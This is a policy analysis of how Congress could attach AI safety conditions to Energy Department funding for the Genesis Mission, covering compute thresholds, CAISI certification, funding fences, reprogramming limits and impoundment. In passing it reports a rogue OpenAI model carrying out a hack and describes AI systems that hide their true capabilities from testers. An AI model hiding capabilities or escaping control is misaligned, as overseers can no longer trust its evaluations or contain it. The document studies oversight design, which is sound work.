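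The phrase "in advance in writing" also has a precedent in the bill, which bars the department from guaranteeing certain loans for advanced reactors unless the director of OMB has certified in that way that the project complies. The wording prevents officials from spending first and completing the paperwork later. Genesis money at other agencies would need matching clauses in those agencies' bills.

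### Which systems the condition covers

A condition that named only the Genesis Mission would be easy to evade, whereas a threshold for the computing used to train a model depends on a measurable fact. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. New York's rewritten law, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definitions. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁹ operations a second would have to run continuously for 116 days to reach the threshold.

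Drafters who copied these definitions into a federal funding condition would create several gaps:

- **Federal activity.** Both states exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. That makes sense in a state law about companies, but in a funding condition the Energy Department could argue that its own program poses no such risk by definition.
- **Borrowed models.** Both laws count later fine-tuning toward the threshold, but only modifications that "the developer" applies. A laboratory that adapted a company's model might argue that it need count only its own work.
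- **Specialized models.** A biology model might use far less computing power and have too narrow a purpose to qualify. LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, expects that combining large biological datasets, frontier-scale models and automated laboratories could greatly speed up discovery. The same combination could help someone design a pathogen.

Testing for dangerous capabilities would catch specialized models, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. The laboratories would therefore have to run a short screening test on smaller models too, which would take time and money.

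Any numerical threshold in the condition will also become outdated. As training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing power, while ordinary models come to exceed the threshold. New York first defined large developers as those spending more than $5 million on one model and more than $100 million in total, then switched to a revenue test within months, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

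Legislators have tried several ways to keep thresholds current. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year and favor definitions that outsiders can verify. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would let a Commerce Department official review the threshold every two years and raise it, but not lower it. Raising the threshold would exempt more ordinary models, but the official could never bring a small, dangerous one back under the law.

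An annual rider gives Congress a chance to revise the number each year, though the embryo research rider shows that members may renew old wording for decades. The sample clause lets the evaluator add models through the screening test but not remove them:

> "Covered model" means an AI model (1) whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, counting all earlier training and later modification by any person, or (2) that shows a dangerous capability in the evaluator's screening test. Federal ownership or use does not exempt a model.

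### What the laboratory must show

The California and New York laws rely mainly on documents, requiring large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A California Assembly committee noted that an earlier version of SB 53 set no particular standards for these plans. If a funding condition required only a framework, a laboratory could collect the money with a well-written plan that did not work.

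A funding condition should require evidence from tests, and some of that evidence has to come before training, because a check just before release would be too late for a model that got out during training. Containment aims to prevent events like the hack by a rogue OpenAI model that *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July. Before training, the evaluator should also check that thieves could not copy the model's weights.

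The definition of deployment also needs care. Both state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Under that definition, a national laboratory could connect a model to its own robotic equipment without deploying it.

The state laws also define incidents too narrowly. They count the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A California Assembly committee analysis lists this narrowing among the changes to SB 53. A laboratory could therefore lose a dangerous model to a foreign government and not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The FRONTIER Act omits the injury requirement.

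Congress could also define incidents too broadly. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines incidents to include any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". That would cover many ordinary software errors, and reports of those errors could make the important reports harder to find.

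The sample clause combines the FRONTIER Act's approach to incidents with New York's 72-hour deadline, which is much shorter than California's 15 days:

> The evaluator shall certify training only after it has tested the containment of the training system and the security of the model's weights. It shall certify deployment only if its own tests show that the model, with safeguards in place, gives no significant help beyond public sources in making weapons or attacking computer networks. "Deployment" includes use inside the laboratory. The laboratory shall report any theft of weights or loss of control to the evaluator within 72 hours, whether or not anyone suffers harm.

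Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this clause does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks. That bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The managers of a science program can nearly always claim enormous benefits, so a similar test would rarely hold back any money.

### Who certifies the model

The Energy Secretary is the weakest choice of certifier because he would be certifying his own program. The department's Office of Enterprise Assessments is only a little better. Hawley and Blumenthal would put their testing program in the Energy Department. That could work for models that companies build with their own money, but not for the department's own models.

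CAISI is the obvious candidate because it belongs to a different department, but it is small and depends on NIST for its budget. To address these limits, Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 discussion draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years, let the center pay technical experts up to the Vice President's salary, and allow it to collect fees from large developers and spend them without a new appropriation.

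Their draft also bars any government from regulating an organization's activities using information that the organization gives CAISI. A contractor running a national laboratory could argue that withholding its money because of a CAISI test counts as regulation. A funding condition would need to state that it is exempt from this bar.

Private evaluators could supply more staff. Cybersecurity Dive reported that under the discussion draft, CAISI would license independent organizations to audit large developers, but each developer would have to hire its own auditor. A New York State Senate bill on outside verifiers would likewise let the developer hire the firm that checks it. States disagree about whether to require outside audits. New York omitted them from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, while IAPP's *A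 bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes them as the main distinguishing feature of the Illinois law.

An auditor that depends on its client for future work has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this by threatening verifiers with the loss of their license if models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless they had flagged the problem and the developer ignored it. A federal program can avoid much of the conflict more simply, because Congress can pay the evaluator directly:

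> CAISI shall be the evaluator. The Department of Energy may not choose, pay or direct the persons who conduct the tests. If CAISI does not finish an evaluation within 90 days, a licensed verifier that CAISI has selected in advance shall complete it within 60 days. The evaluator shall send its full results to the Committees on Appropriations when it sends them to the Department.

CAISI would still not be independent of the President, who supervises both the Commerce and Energy Departments. Sending the results to Congress at the same time would at least make it harder for officials to suppress or soften a bad result.

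### What happens after a failure, and who can waive the condition

The simplest penalty would stop all money for a model that failed its tests. However, it would also stop the staff who could fix the model or guard its weights. The sample clause leaves money for that work:

> If the evaluator refuses a certificate, the laboratory may use covered funds on the model only to correct the failure, secure the weights or delete the model. A certificate expires after 12 months or when the laboratory substantially modifies the model. The evaluator shall suspend the certificate after any theft of the weights or loss of control of the model.

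Certificates need an expiry date because tests can miss dangers. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers AI systems that hide their true capabilities from their designers, and a good test result is weak evidence that such a system is safe. The bill also requires testers to match or exceed the methods that outsiders are likely to use to get around a model's safeguards. Better testing would make missed dangers less likely but wouldn't rule them out.

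The last clause concerns waivers. A waiver like the one in section 301 of H.R. 9022, which the Secretary can explain afterward, would let the department deploy an uncertified model before Congress knew about it. Removing the waiver altogether could leave the government without a defensive tool during a cyberattack. A narrow version would cover one model for a limited time:

> The Secretary may waive this section for one model for up to 60 days if delay would seriously endanger national security. The waiver takes effect three days after the Committees on Appropriations receive the Secretary's reasons and any test results. The Secretary may not renew it.

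Even this depends on the President accepting that he must give advance notice, which President Bush treated as a courtesy in 2003.

### A $200 million award with a 25 percent fence

Suppose the department awards a national laboratory $200 million to train a frontier model and use it in research. That is more than the 12 larger Genesis awards of October 2026 combined. The award is signed on July 1, 2027, after the evaluator has approved the laboratory's containment and weight security. Congress has added a fence:

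> The Department may not obligate $50,000,000 of this award until the evaluator certifies the model for deployment.

The laboratory has immediate access to $150 million, which will last until September 30, 2028, if it spends $10 million a month. The award requires the laboratory to submit the finished model by April 1, 2028, and the evaluator has until June 30 to evaluate it. At that rate, the laboratory will have spent $120 million by June 30 and have $30 million left.

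| What happens | Key dates | Effect on the money |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes | Certificate on June 30, 2028 | The $50 million is available three months before the first $150 million runs out |
| The model fails, then passes | Failure on June 30; new version on September 1; second result by November 30 | The remaining $30 million must last five months, so spending falls to $6 million a month |
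| The laboratory submits the model three months late | Submission on July 1; result by September 29 | The result arrives one day before the money runs out |
| CAISI misses its deadline | A licensed verifier takes over on July 1 and finishes by August 30 | Work continues without a break |
| The model never passes | No certificate | The $50 million stays locked and the laboratory cannot deploy the model |

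If the money for the award stays available until spent, a late certificate only delays the $50 million. But if the award came from two-year money that expired on September 30, 2028, the laboratory whose model passed on its second attempt in November would lose the $50 million. Congress could avoid this by using money without an expiry date. It could also specify what happens to the money if the model never passes, for example by returning it to other research at the Office of Science.

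The hardest choice is what to do with the money if CAISI misses its evaluation deadline. If the money became available automatically, an administration could defeat the condition by leaving the center short of staff. If it were withheld indefinitely, the same shortage could end a program that Congress wanted. A second evaluator reduces both risks.

The department would also have to write its contracts to account for the fence. Section 301(c) requires it either to fund most multi-year awards in full at the start or to make later payments depend on future appropriations. Congress would already have provided the $50 million, but the department could not yet commit it. Dividing the award into two separately funded phases would probably satisfy both the fence and Section 301(c).

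The fence alone is not enough, because the laboratory will already have a trained model when the test results arrive and could decide to do without the last $50 million. The ban on deploying an uncertified model is therefore more important. Both depend on an evaluator who is willing to fail a model after the government has spent $120 million on it. Congress could ease the pressure to pass the model by requiring an earlier test partway through training, when the government has spent less.

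### How published proposals compare

The main proposals from 2025 and 2026 regulate AI companies instead of attaching conditions to federal money.

| Proposal | Systems covered | Who evaluates them | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department, with outside testers where feasible | None automatically |
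| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Models above a computing threshold, with most duties for big spenders | Private verifiers with a Commerce Department license | Verifier recommends fixes, and regulations decide when they are mandatory |
| House "kill switch" bill, July 2026 | Risky models | Federal government | Government could restrict or shut down the model |
| Sample condition | Models above 10²⁶ operations or with a dangerous capability | CAISI, with a licensed verifier as backup | No deployment, and part of the money stays locked |

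Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes closest to the sample condition, because it would bar developers from deploying a covered model without taking part in the testing program. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. But developers would only have to take part and hand over information, so they could still deploy a model that did badly in testing. The program would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

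The FRONTIER Act has much more detail on evaluators, but it would probably not cover the national laboratories. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Assessments by licensed verifiers apply only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argued that these thresholds spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. A laboratory could come under the bill's rules indirectly by using a large company's model, but the rules would probably not cover a model it trained itself.

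None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. According to ArcaMax, a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary reviews, so federal testing of new frontier models depends on developers' cooperation for now. A funding condition could be easier to pass because it would apply only to programs the government pays for.

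### Fixed rules or flexible standards

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. Licensed verifiers would judge whether each of the largest developers had an adequate safety framework, and their methods could change along with models and best practices. A test that Congress wrote into a spending act in 2027 might be useless by 2028, when the laboratory in the example submits its model.

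Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes a more gradual approach, in which California starts with transparency and collects evidence for later regulation. Congress could similarly require only tests and reports in the first year and add a passing standard later. But a reporting requirement did not stop DARPA's data-mining program, and a first-year condition like this would let laboratories deploy models that did badly on the tests.

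A condition should be specific enough for an official deciding whether to release money to tell whether the laboratory has met it. If the text requires only "appropriate safeguards", the Secretary decides what counts, and auditors and members of Congress have no standard to check that decision against. King makes a strong case for flexible testing methods but does not show that Congress should also leave the consequences flexible. The sample condition lets CAISI update its tests, while the act fixes which models need a certificate, who issues it and what happens without one.

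The strongest objection to fixed consequences is that they could cause delay. The White House has warned that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Stan cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at under three percent, although private investment in AI is 23 times higher in the United States.

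Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, sees the competition as a long race to spread AI through the economy more than a sprint to one breakthrough, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. On that view, delaying one federal model by a few months would matter little, although slow approvals across many models could hold back their spread. In the example, the laboratory keeps working during the 90-day evaluation and loses only the early use of its model, which is a small loss for a civilian science program. Congress could reduce the delay by letting CAISI test unfinished versions during training, leaving less to examine in the final evaluation.

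## Can the executive pay for an AI program with money meant for something else?

The executive branch can legally direct a good deal of existing money toward AI without asking Congress, because Congress writes many accounts broadly and has passed several laws that let agencies move funds. An agency breaks the law if it spends money outside the purpose of the appropriation or exceeds a limit in the appropriations act. Courts can take years to decide whether an agency has broken the law, and the agency may keep spending in the meantime. Redirecting money is different from refusing to spend it, which the National Science Foundation did with $1.4 billion of research funds over the past year, according to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

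### How agencies move money

An agency with a broad account may not have to move money to fund an AI program. For fiscal 2025, Congress kept most science agencies' totals near the previous year's level but did not specify amounts for individual programs. The Energy Department then more than quadrupled its geothermal funding. Within the Office of Science, it raised funding for isotope work by 30 percent and cut workforce development by 22 percent, as AIP's *The Week of July 7, 2025* (2025) reported. Democrats who oversee the department's appropriations called the spending plan "in defiance" of the law, but they had little text to cite because the law set only totals. An administration could increase AI spending in the same way.

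If the act sets amounts for programs, an agency must reprogram money to change those amounts within one account. No general statute forbids reprogramming, so the limits come from each year's appropriations act.

A permanent law bars transfers of money from one account to another unless a statute authorizes them. The Energy Department's founding act allows it to transfer up to 5 percent between accounts, but only when an appropriations act permits it. H.R. 9022, the House's Energy and Water bill for fiscal 2027, authorizes only particular transfers, such as $98.8 million from naval reactors to the nuclear energy office for a test reactor.

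Agencies can also pay each other for work under the Economy Act, a 1932 law that lets one agency order goods or services from another at cost. The Defense Department could pay a national laboratory to train a military model, as long as the training fits the purpose of the Defense appropriation. Section 502 of H.R. 9022 restricts transfers into and out of the Energy Department but exempts these payments. It also leaves them out of the six-monthly report on transfers, so the committees could easily miss them. An AI rider that covered only money appropriated to the Energy Department would not cover them either, though the sample condition's broader wording probably would.

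Finally, some statutes let the President redirect money after declaring a national emergency. Section 2808 of title 10, for example, allows the Defense Department to spend unused construction money on military projects that Congress never approved. Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution, but the President can veto it.

### The limits in section 301

Section 301 of H.R. 9022 sets most of the rules for moving the Energy Department's annual money. It bars the department from starting a program, project or activity that Congress has not funded, or even preparing a request for proposals for one. The department must spend its money in the amounts listed in a table in the committee report. It may depart from those amounts by reprogramming, but not to create or eliminate a program.

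The department must notify both appropriations committees at least 30 days ahead and get their approval before raising or lowering a line by more than $5 million or 10 percent, whichever is less. The 10 percent limit therefore applies to lines below $50 million, and the $5 million limit to larger ones. Changes within these limits need no permission. The table below applies the rule to two round numbers and three real lines from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

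| Budget line | Size | Change allowed without approval | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical small line | $40 million | $4 million | 10 percent |
| U.S. contributions to the ITER fusion project, fiscal 2026 | $170.7 million | $5 million | 2.9 percent |
| Hypothetical larger line | $200 million | $5 million | 2.5 percent |
| Nuclear physics operation and maintenance, fiscal 2026 | $711.1 million | $5 million | 0.7 percent |
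| High energy physics research, fiscal 2026 | $861.2 million | $5 million | 0.6 percent |

The limit applies to the total change over the period the act covers, so the department cannot split a large move into several small ones. If it took $5 million from each line to collect $293.8 million for AI, the size of its March 2026 call for Genesis proposals, it would need 59 lines of at least $50 million each. The line that received the money would also grow by far more than $5 million, so the department would need approval anyway.

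The approval requirement is the weakest part of the section because it is a committee veto. The Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), and presidents of both parties have since treated clauses requiring committee approval as requiring only notice. If a court agreed, the department would argue that it could move any amount after 30 days' notice. Congress could reply that, without a valid exception, the department must follow the amounts in the table. The ban on creating a program by reprogramming does not have this problem because no committee can lift it.

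The Secretary can waive all of these rules by citing a substantial risk to national security, which would be an easy claim to make for a program that the President has compared to the Manhattan Project. But a waiver would not change the purpose of an appropriation or lift the separate limits on transfers in section 502.

For now, the corresponding provisions of the fiscal 2026 act govern the department's money. Congress renews Section 301 in each year's act, and the fiscal 2024 act had the same $5 million and 10 percent limits. A dispute over Genesis awards from 2026 would depend on the wording of the 2026 act, including any changes negotiators made.

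### Is the Genesis Mission a new program?

If the Genesis Mission is a new program, the department may not use annual appropriations to start it until Congress funds it, but section 301 hardly restricts the mission if it is a new name for work that Congress already funds.

Most of the evidence suggests that the Mission's research awards are existing work under a new name. According to *The Genesis Mission*, a funding notice from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, six Energy Department offices jointly issued the March call. A presentation from Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory, lists the topics that the nuclear physics and high energy physics offices sponsored. An office that pays for AI research in its own field from its own budget line has not reprogrammed any money. For example, the high energy physics office could spend $100 million of its research line on AI projects without giving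 the committees 30 days' notice, as long as the projects were still high energy physics research.

The first $320 million in awards had a similar origin. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) attributed the money to the 2025 reconciliation act and "other DOE appropriations". *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) described a mix of new initiatives and programs that the department had already planned, some since 2024. The reconciliation act also provides for an "American science cloud", so the department has a statutory basis for part of the Mission's computing platform.

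The proposed Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum looks much more like a new program. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, classes it among the offices with entirely new missions rather than those taking over existing work. Both chambers declined the $1.2 billion request for it, so if the department built an office on that scale with annual appropriations, it would have difficulty arguing that Congress had already funded it.

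Congress could settle the question by giving the Mission its own budget line. The department would then clearly have authority to run the Mission, but section 301 would bar it from adding more than $5 million to the line without going through the committees. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reports that the House committee has asked for more detail on the Mission's program costs and infrastructure needs. Until the committee gets an answer, it can't reliably tell how much money the department is moving.

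### The reports of diverted research money

In 2026 scientists and commentators complained that the department was paying for Genesis with money taken from other research. Lockwood, a specialist in scientific computing, wrote that the $293 million in the March call was not new investment. As he understands it, the department took the money from program offices' research budgets, relabeled it as Genesis money and made the same offices compete to get it back.

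Zhang noted in November that Gil has disputed reports of diversion. His denial and Lockwood's account may both be accurate, depending on what counts as diversion. If the money stayed in its original budget lines and paid for research in the same fields, the department probably did not divert it in the legal sense. But a physicist could still have lost a grant renewal because the office had put the money into AI projects.

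The size of the shift is uncertain. *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* (Klein 2026), an article on the website of a company that sells grant-writing software, claims that the department redirected an additional 10 percent of nuclear physics grant money to Genesis. The article cites no source for the figure, so it is poor evidence. A better test would compare each office's awards before and after the Mission began, using the award notices that section 301 requires.

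If the department did keep the money in its original lines, a safety rider on a particular science account would still apply, because the money never left the account. But the department would not need to tell Congress that it was starting a large AI program, so members would have less opportunity to ask for safety terms beforehand.

### Asking Congress to redirect the money

The administration asked Congress to approve the $1.2 billion. The *Department of Energy* chapter of the White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposed repurposing money from the 2021 infrastructure law to support seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Congress had appropriated that money for other purposes, such as clean energy demonstrations and carbon dioxide pipelines, so the department needed a new law to spend it on AI.

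The House committee agreed to use some of the money but chose a different purpose. Section 313 of H.R. 9022 would move $2.775 billion in unspent infrastructure money, with $2.675 billion going to nuclear reactor projects and $100 million to loan guarantees for advanced reactors. The section names the four accounts the money would come from and the amount taken from each. It limits the $2.675 billion to particular reactor awards and related work, and requires a report within 15 days on every amount moved.

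An AI transfer could work the same way. If Congress later approves money for the supercomputers, it can add a safety condition to the section that moves the funds, and the department will have a strong reason to accept that condition.

### The border wall

The border wall dispute shows what can happen when a president moves money after Congress has refused most of a request. President Trump wanted $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border in fiscal 2019, and the disagreement closed much of the government for 35 days. In February 2019 Congress provided $1.375 billion, and only for fencing in the Rio Grande Valley in Texas. Trump signed the act on February 15 and declared a national emergency the same day. The White House said it would find up to $6.7 billion more from three sources:

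| Source | Amount | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Forfeiture Fund, which holds seized assets | About $600 million | A law that lets the Treasury use the fund for law enforcement |
| Defense Department counterdrug money | Up to $2.5 billion | Section 284 of title 10, which allows the military to build fences on drug-smuggling routes for other agencies |
| Military construction money | $3.6 billion | Section 2808 of title 10, which requires a national emergency |

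Only the military construction money depended on the emergency declaration. The counterdrug account held far less than $2.5 billion, so the Pentagon moved money into it from other accounts, starting with $1 billion meant for Army personnel. It relied on section 8005 of the year's defense appropriations act, which allowed the Pentagon to transfer up to $4 billion for "unforeseen military requirements" but barred transfers for any item that Congress had denied.

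In September 2019 GAO concluded that the counterdrug transfers were lawful. It reasoned that Congress had given the Department of Homeland Security less than the President wanted for fencing, but had not denied the Pentagon money for its counterdrug support. GAO also considered the need unforeseen, because Homeland Security had not asked the Pentagon for help until February.

Haywood Gilliam, a federal district judge in California, had already reached the opposite conclusion in a case brought by the Sierra Club and the Southern Border Communities Coalition. He treated the wall itself as the item, and Congress had refused to fund it at the level the President wanted. He also reasoned that the need was not unforeseen, because the President had been asking for the wall for more than a year. Gilliam blocked the construction in May 2019 and made his order permanent in June.

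On July 26, 2019, the Supreme Court suspended Gilliam's order by five votes to four. The majority said the government had sufficiently shown that the groups had no right to sue over whether the Pentagon had complied with section 8005. Construction could continue while the case went on, though the Court did not rule that the transfers were lawful.

Other courts disagreed with each other. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in June 2020 that the counterdrug transfers were unlawful, and in October ruled against the use of military construction money. A district judge in Texas had also blocked the use of construction money, but the Fifth Circuit put his order on hold and in December 2020 decided that El Paso County and a local rights group could not sue. A district judge in Washington, D.C. dismissed a suit by the House of Representatives, but an appeals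 court later revived part of it.

Twice in 2019, both chambers of Congress passed resolutions to end the emergency, with some Republican votes. Trump vetoed both, and neither chamber reached the two-thirds majority needed to override him. In February 2020 the Pentagon moved another $3.8 billion, bringing the total from military accounts to almost $10 billion.

The Supreme Court agreed to hear the California case and scheduled argument for February 2021. President Biden ended the emergency and paused construction on his first day in office, so the Court canceled the argument. In July 2021 the Court set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment because circumstances had changed, and the parties settled in 2023. The Court never decided whether the transfers were legal. By the time Trump left office, his administration had built about 450 miles of barrier, most of it replacing older structures.

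The disagreement over the word "denied" could recur with AI. Section 301(f) of H.R. 9022 bars reprogramming that increases money for a program whose funds the act has "denied or restricted". If the final act omits the $1.2 billion, the Energy Department could use GAO's reasoning from 2019 to argue that Congress had declined to provide new money but had not denied the program funds. Congress could prevent that argument by barring the use of funds in this or any other act for the AI office, or by including the Senate's proposed ceiling on Genesis work in the act.

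The money also moved much faster than the courts. A training run can finish within months, so a ruling two years later would not undo it. To apply section 8005, a judge has to second-guess the Pentagon about what was "unforeseen." The sample condition would give the judge a clearer question, which is whether an evaluator issued a certificate.

### The Intel stake and military pay

In 2025 the second Trump administration tested the limits of appropriations in two more ways, by changing what the government received for its money and by using research funds to pay salaries.

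The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided money to help companies build semiconductor factories in the United States. On August 22, 2025, Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10 percent in the company for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS grants that the government had awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from an existing program to make secure chips for the military.

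The statute lets the Commerce Department make grants and enter into "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate, but it does not expressly authorize the department to buy shares. Supporters of the deal could argue that the broad phrase "other transactions" covers buying stock, and that taxpayers were better off with shares than with nothing in return. Critics argued that Congress had created incentives for building factories, not an investment fund, and that the share purchase did not require Intel to build anything.

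The deal also removed terms from Intel's earlier $2.2 billion grant that had let the government reclaim money or share in the company's profits. Officials and a company could likewise agree to drop an AI safety condition that exists only in an award agreement. They could not drop a condition that Congress has put in the statute, although the department might still interpret it narrowly.

The dispute over military pay began when funding lapsed on October 1, 2025. Service members were due to be paid on October 15, but Congress had not yet appropriated personnel money for the new fiscal year. Trump told the Pentagon to pay them anyway, and it found about $8 billion in unspent research and development funds from the previous year.

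Congress provides research money for two years, so it was still available and the payments probably complied with the time rule. The difficulty was whether research money could be used for military pay. Trump's memorandum told the Pentagon to use funds with a "reasonable, logical relationship" to military pay, and GAO uses a similar test to decide whether an expense fits an appropriation. But under another long-standing GAO rule, an agency that has a specific appropriation for an expense may not pay for it from a more general one, even after the specific money runs out. Congress has separate appropriations for military personnel, so the legal case for using research money was weak.

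Few members of Congress wanted to argue that troops should go unpaid, and the shutdown ended on November 12, before any court had ruled on the payments. An AI program would probably attract less sympathy, but a defensive AI system might attract as much during a major cyberattack. The episode also shows how useful multi-year research money is to an administration that needs money quickly. The Energy Department's money is more flexible, since most of its science funds never expire.

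### Conditions that the executive adds to grants

The executive can also attach its own conditions to money Congress has provided. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that used federal grants to discourage states from regulating AI. It directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous. States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42.45 billion broadband program from the 2021 infrastructure law, the money left over after they had paid to build networks. The order also directed other agencies to consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state's agreement not to pass or enforce such laws.

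Congress had rejected a similar condition five months earlier, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision from the 2025 reconciliation bill that would have linked broadband money to a pause on state AI regulation. The administration therefore could not claim Congress's approval and had to rely on whatever discretion the broadband statute gave the Commerce Department. The order limited the cutoff to what federal law allows.

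The Ninth Circuit considered a comparable order in 2018. Trump had told agencies to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The court ruled two to one that the President could not impose that condition without authority from Congress, which holds the power to set terms on spending. If a statute lets an agency choose among applicants by broad criteria, the agency may still be able to favor applicants whose policies it likes, as long as the criteria relate to the program's purpose.

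The order matters for AI safety because it could target state laws that require developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Conditions on federal money could then weaken safety rules. Congress could prevent this with a sentence barring agencies from using any funds to make a grant depend on a state's AI laws, unless a statute expressly requires it.

The White House budget office has also proposed a much broader rule on research grants. Song (2026) reported in *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* that the rule would give political appointees control over science funding and restrict international collaboration. It had drawn nearly 500,000 public comments by late July. Senators of both parties objected, and the Senate's stopgap bill sought to put the rule on hold (Kovac, *U.S. lawmakers push to put controversial OMB research grant rules on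 hold*).

That hold depends on the stopgap, as AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) pointed out. The Senate's full-year bills would keep the 2024 rates at which agencies reimburse universities for overhead, but they do not repeal or explicitly pause the rule, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation. If Congress passes another stopgap on the same terms, the hold will probably continue. If it passes full-year acts without a similar provision, the budget office can finish the rule.

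An administration that cared about AI safety could, without waiting for Congress, use the same discretion to require grant recipients to run safety tests. The requirement would need some basis in the statute behind each grant program. A later administration could also remove it from new awards without asking Congress, as Trump ended the reporting rules in Biden's AI order.

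## Can the executive refuse to spend money that Congress sets aside for AI safety?

The law generally bars the President from refusing to spend money that Congress has directed an agency to spend. But the current administration has held back billions of dollars since 2025, and some of that money expired before any court made a final ruling on whether withholding it was legal.

Refusing to spend money is a bigger threat to AI safety funding than to a ban on unsafe AI, because officials can obey a ban by doing nothing. Safety testing requires officials to release the money, hire staff and sign contracts, so an administration that opposes the tests can stop them by delaying those steps.

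### What the Impoundment Control Act allows

President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars that Congress had provided for sewage treatment, housing and other programs. Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which gives a president two lawful ways to hold money back. For either one, he must first send Congress a special message stating how much money he is withholding, from which account and why.

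A rescission cancels money permanently, and only Congress can approve one:

1. The President sends the special message, and the agency may stop spending the money it covers.
2. Congress has 45 days to pass a bill canceling all or part of the money. Days in a recess of more than three days do not count. Senators cannot filibuster the bill.
3. If Congress has not completed the bill when the period ends, the agency must make the money available again.

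Congress can therefore refuse a rescission by doing nothing. In June 2025 President Trump used the process as the Act intends, asking Congress to cancel $9.4 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting. Congress dropped some of the cuts and approved the rest, about $9 billion, in July.

A deferral delays spending, but not beyond the end of the fiscal year. The President may defer spending to prepare for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency or changed needs, or where another law specifically allows it. Disagreement with the program is not a permitted reason. NIST could defer part of a testing budget if it found a cheaper supplier of computing, but not because the White House thought the tests were slowing companies down.

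When an agency is trying to spend its money but runs into practical trouble, such as slow contract talks, GAO calls this a programmatic delay, not an impoundment. The Commerce Department could easily use hiring trouble as an excuse for an unspent CAISI budget, since AI companies compete for the same experts.

GAO must review each special message and report to Congress on it. If an administration withholds money without sending a message, GAO reports that too, and the report starts the 45-day period as a message would. If the agency still withholds the money after that period, the head of GAO may notify Congress, wait 25 more days of session, and then sue in the federal district court in Washington. This process can take more than two months. GAO has sued under the Act only once, in 1975 over housing subsidies, and the administration released the money before the court ruled.

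### What the Supreme Court decided in 1975

The Supreme Court's main ruling on impoundment, *Train v. City of New York* (1975), came from a dispute that began before the Act. In 1972 Congress overrode Nixon's veto of a water pollution law. The law authorized up to $5 billion for sewage works in fiscal 1973 and up to $6 billion in fiscal 1974, and directed that these sums "shall be allotted" among the states. Nixon told the Environmental Protection Agency to allot no more than $2 billion for the first year and $3 billion for the second. New York City, which expected a share, sued.

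The government argued that because the law set amounts "not to exceed" a figure, the agency could allot less. The Court ruled unanimously for the city. Justice Byron White wrote that Congress had meant to commit large sums quickly to an urgent problem, and would not have undermined that goal by giving the executive nearly unlimited power to withhold the money.

*Train* rested on the wording of one statute. The government did not claim that the Constitution allows a president to refuse to spend, so the Court did not rule on that question. It also did not decide whether every appropriation is an order to spend the full amount. The case is therefore good authority for enforcing a clear command to fund AI testing, but it would be little help in enforcing the current direction to provide "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

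### Is an appropriation a ceiling or a command?

Trump and his budget director, Russell Vought, argue that an appropriation sets the most an agency may spend and that the President may spend less. They say the 1974 Act unconstitutionally limits a power that presidents had always used. Their favorite precedent is from 1803, when Thomas Jefferson told Congress that he had not spent $50,000 appropriated for gunboats because peace on the Mississippi had made them less urgent. The argument is reasonable when it concerns waste. If NIST could complete every required test for $30 million, few people would want it to spend $40 million.

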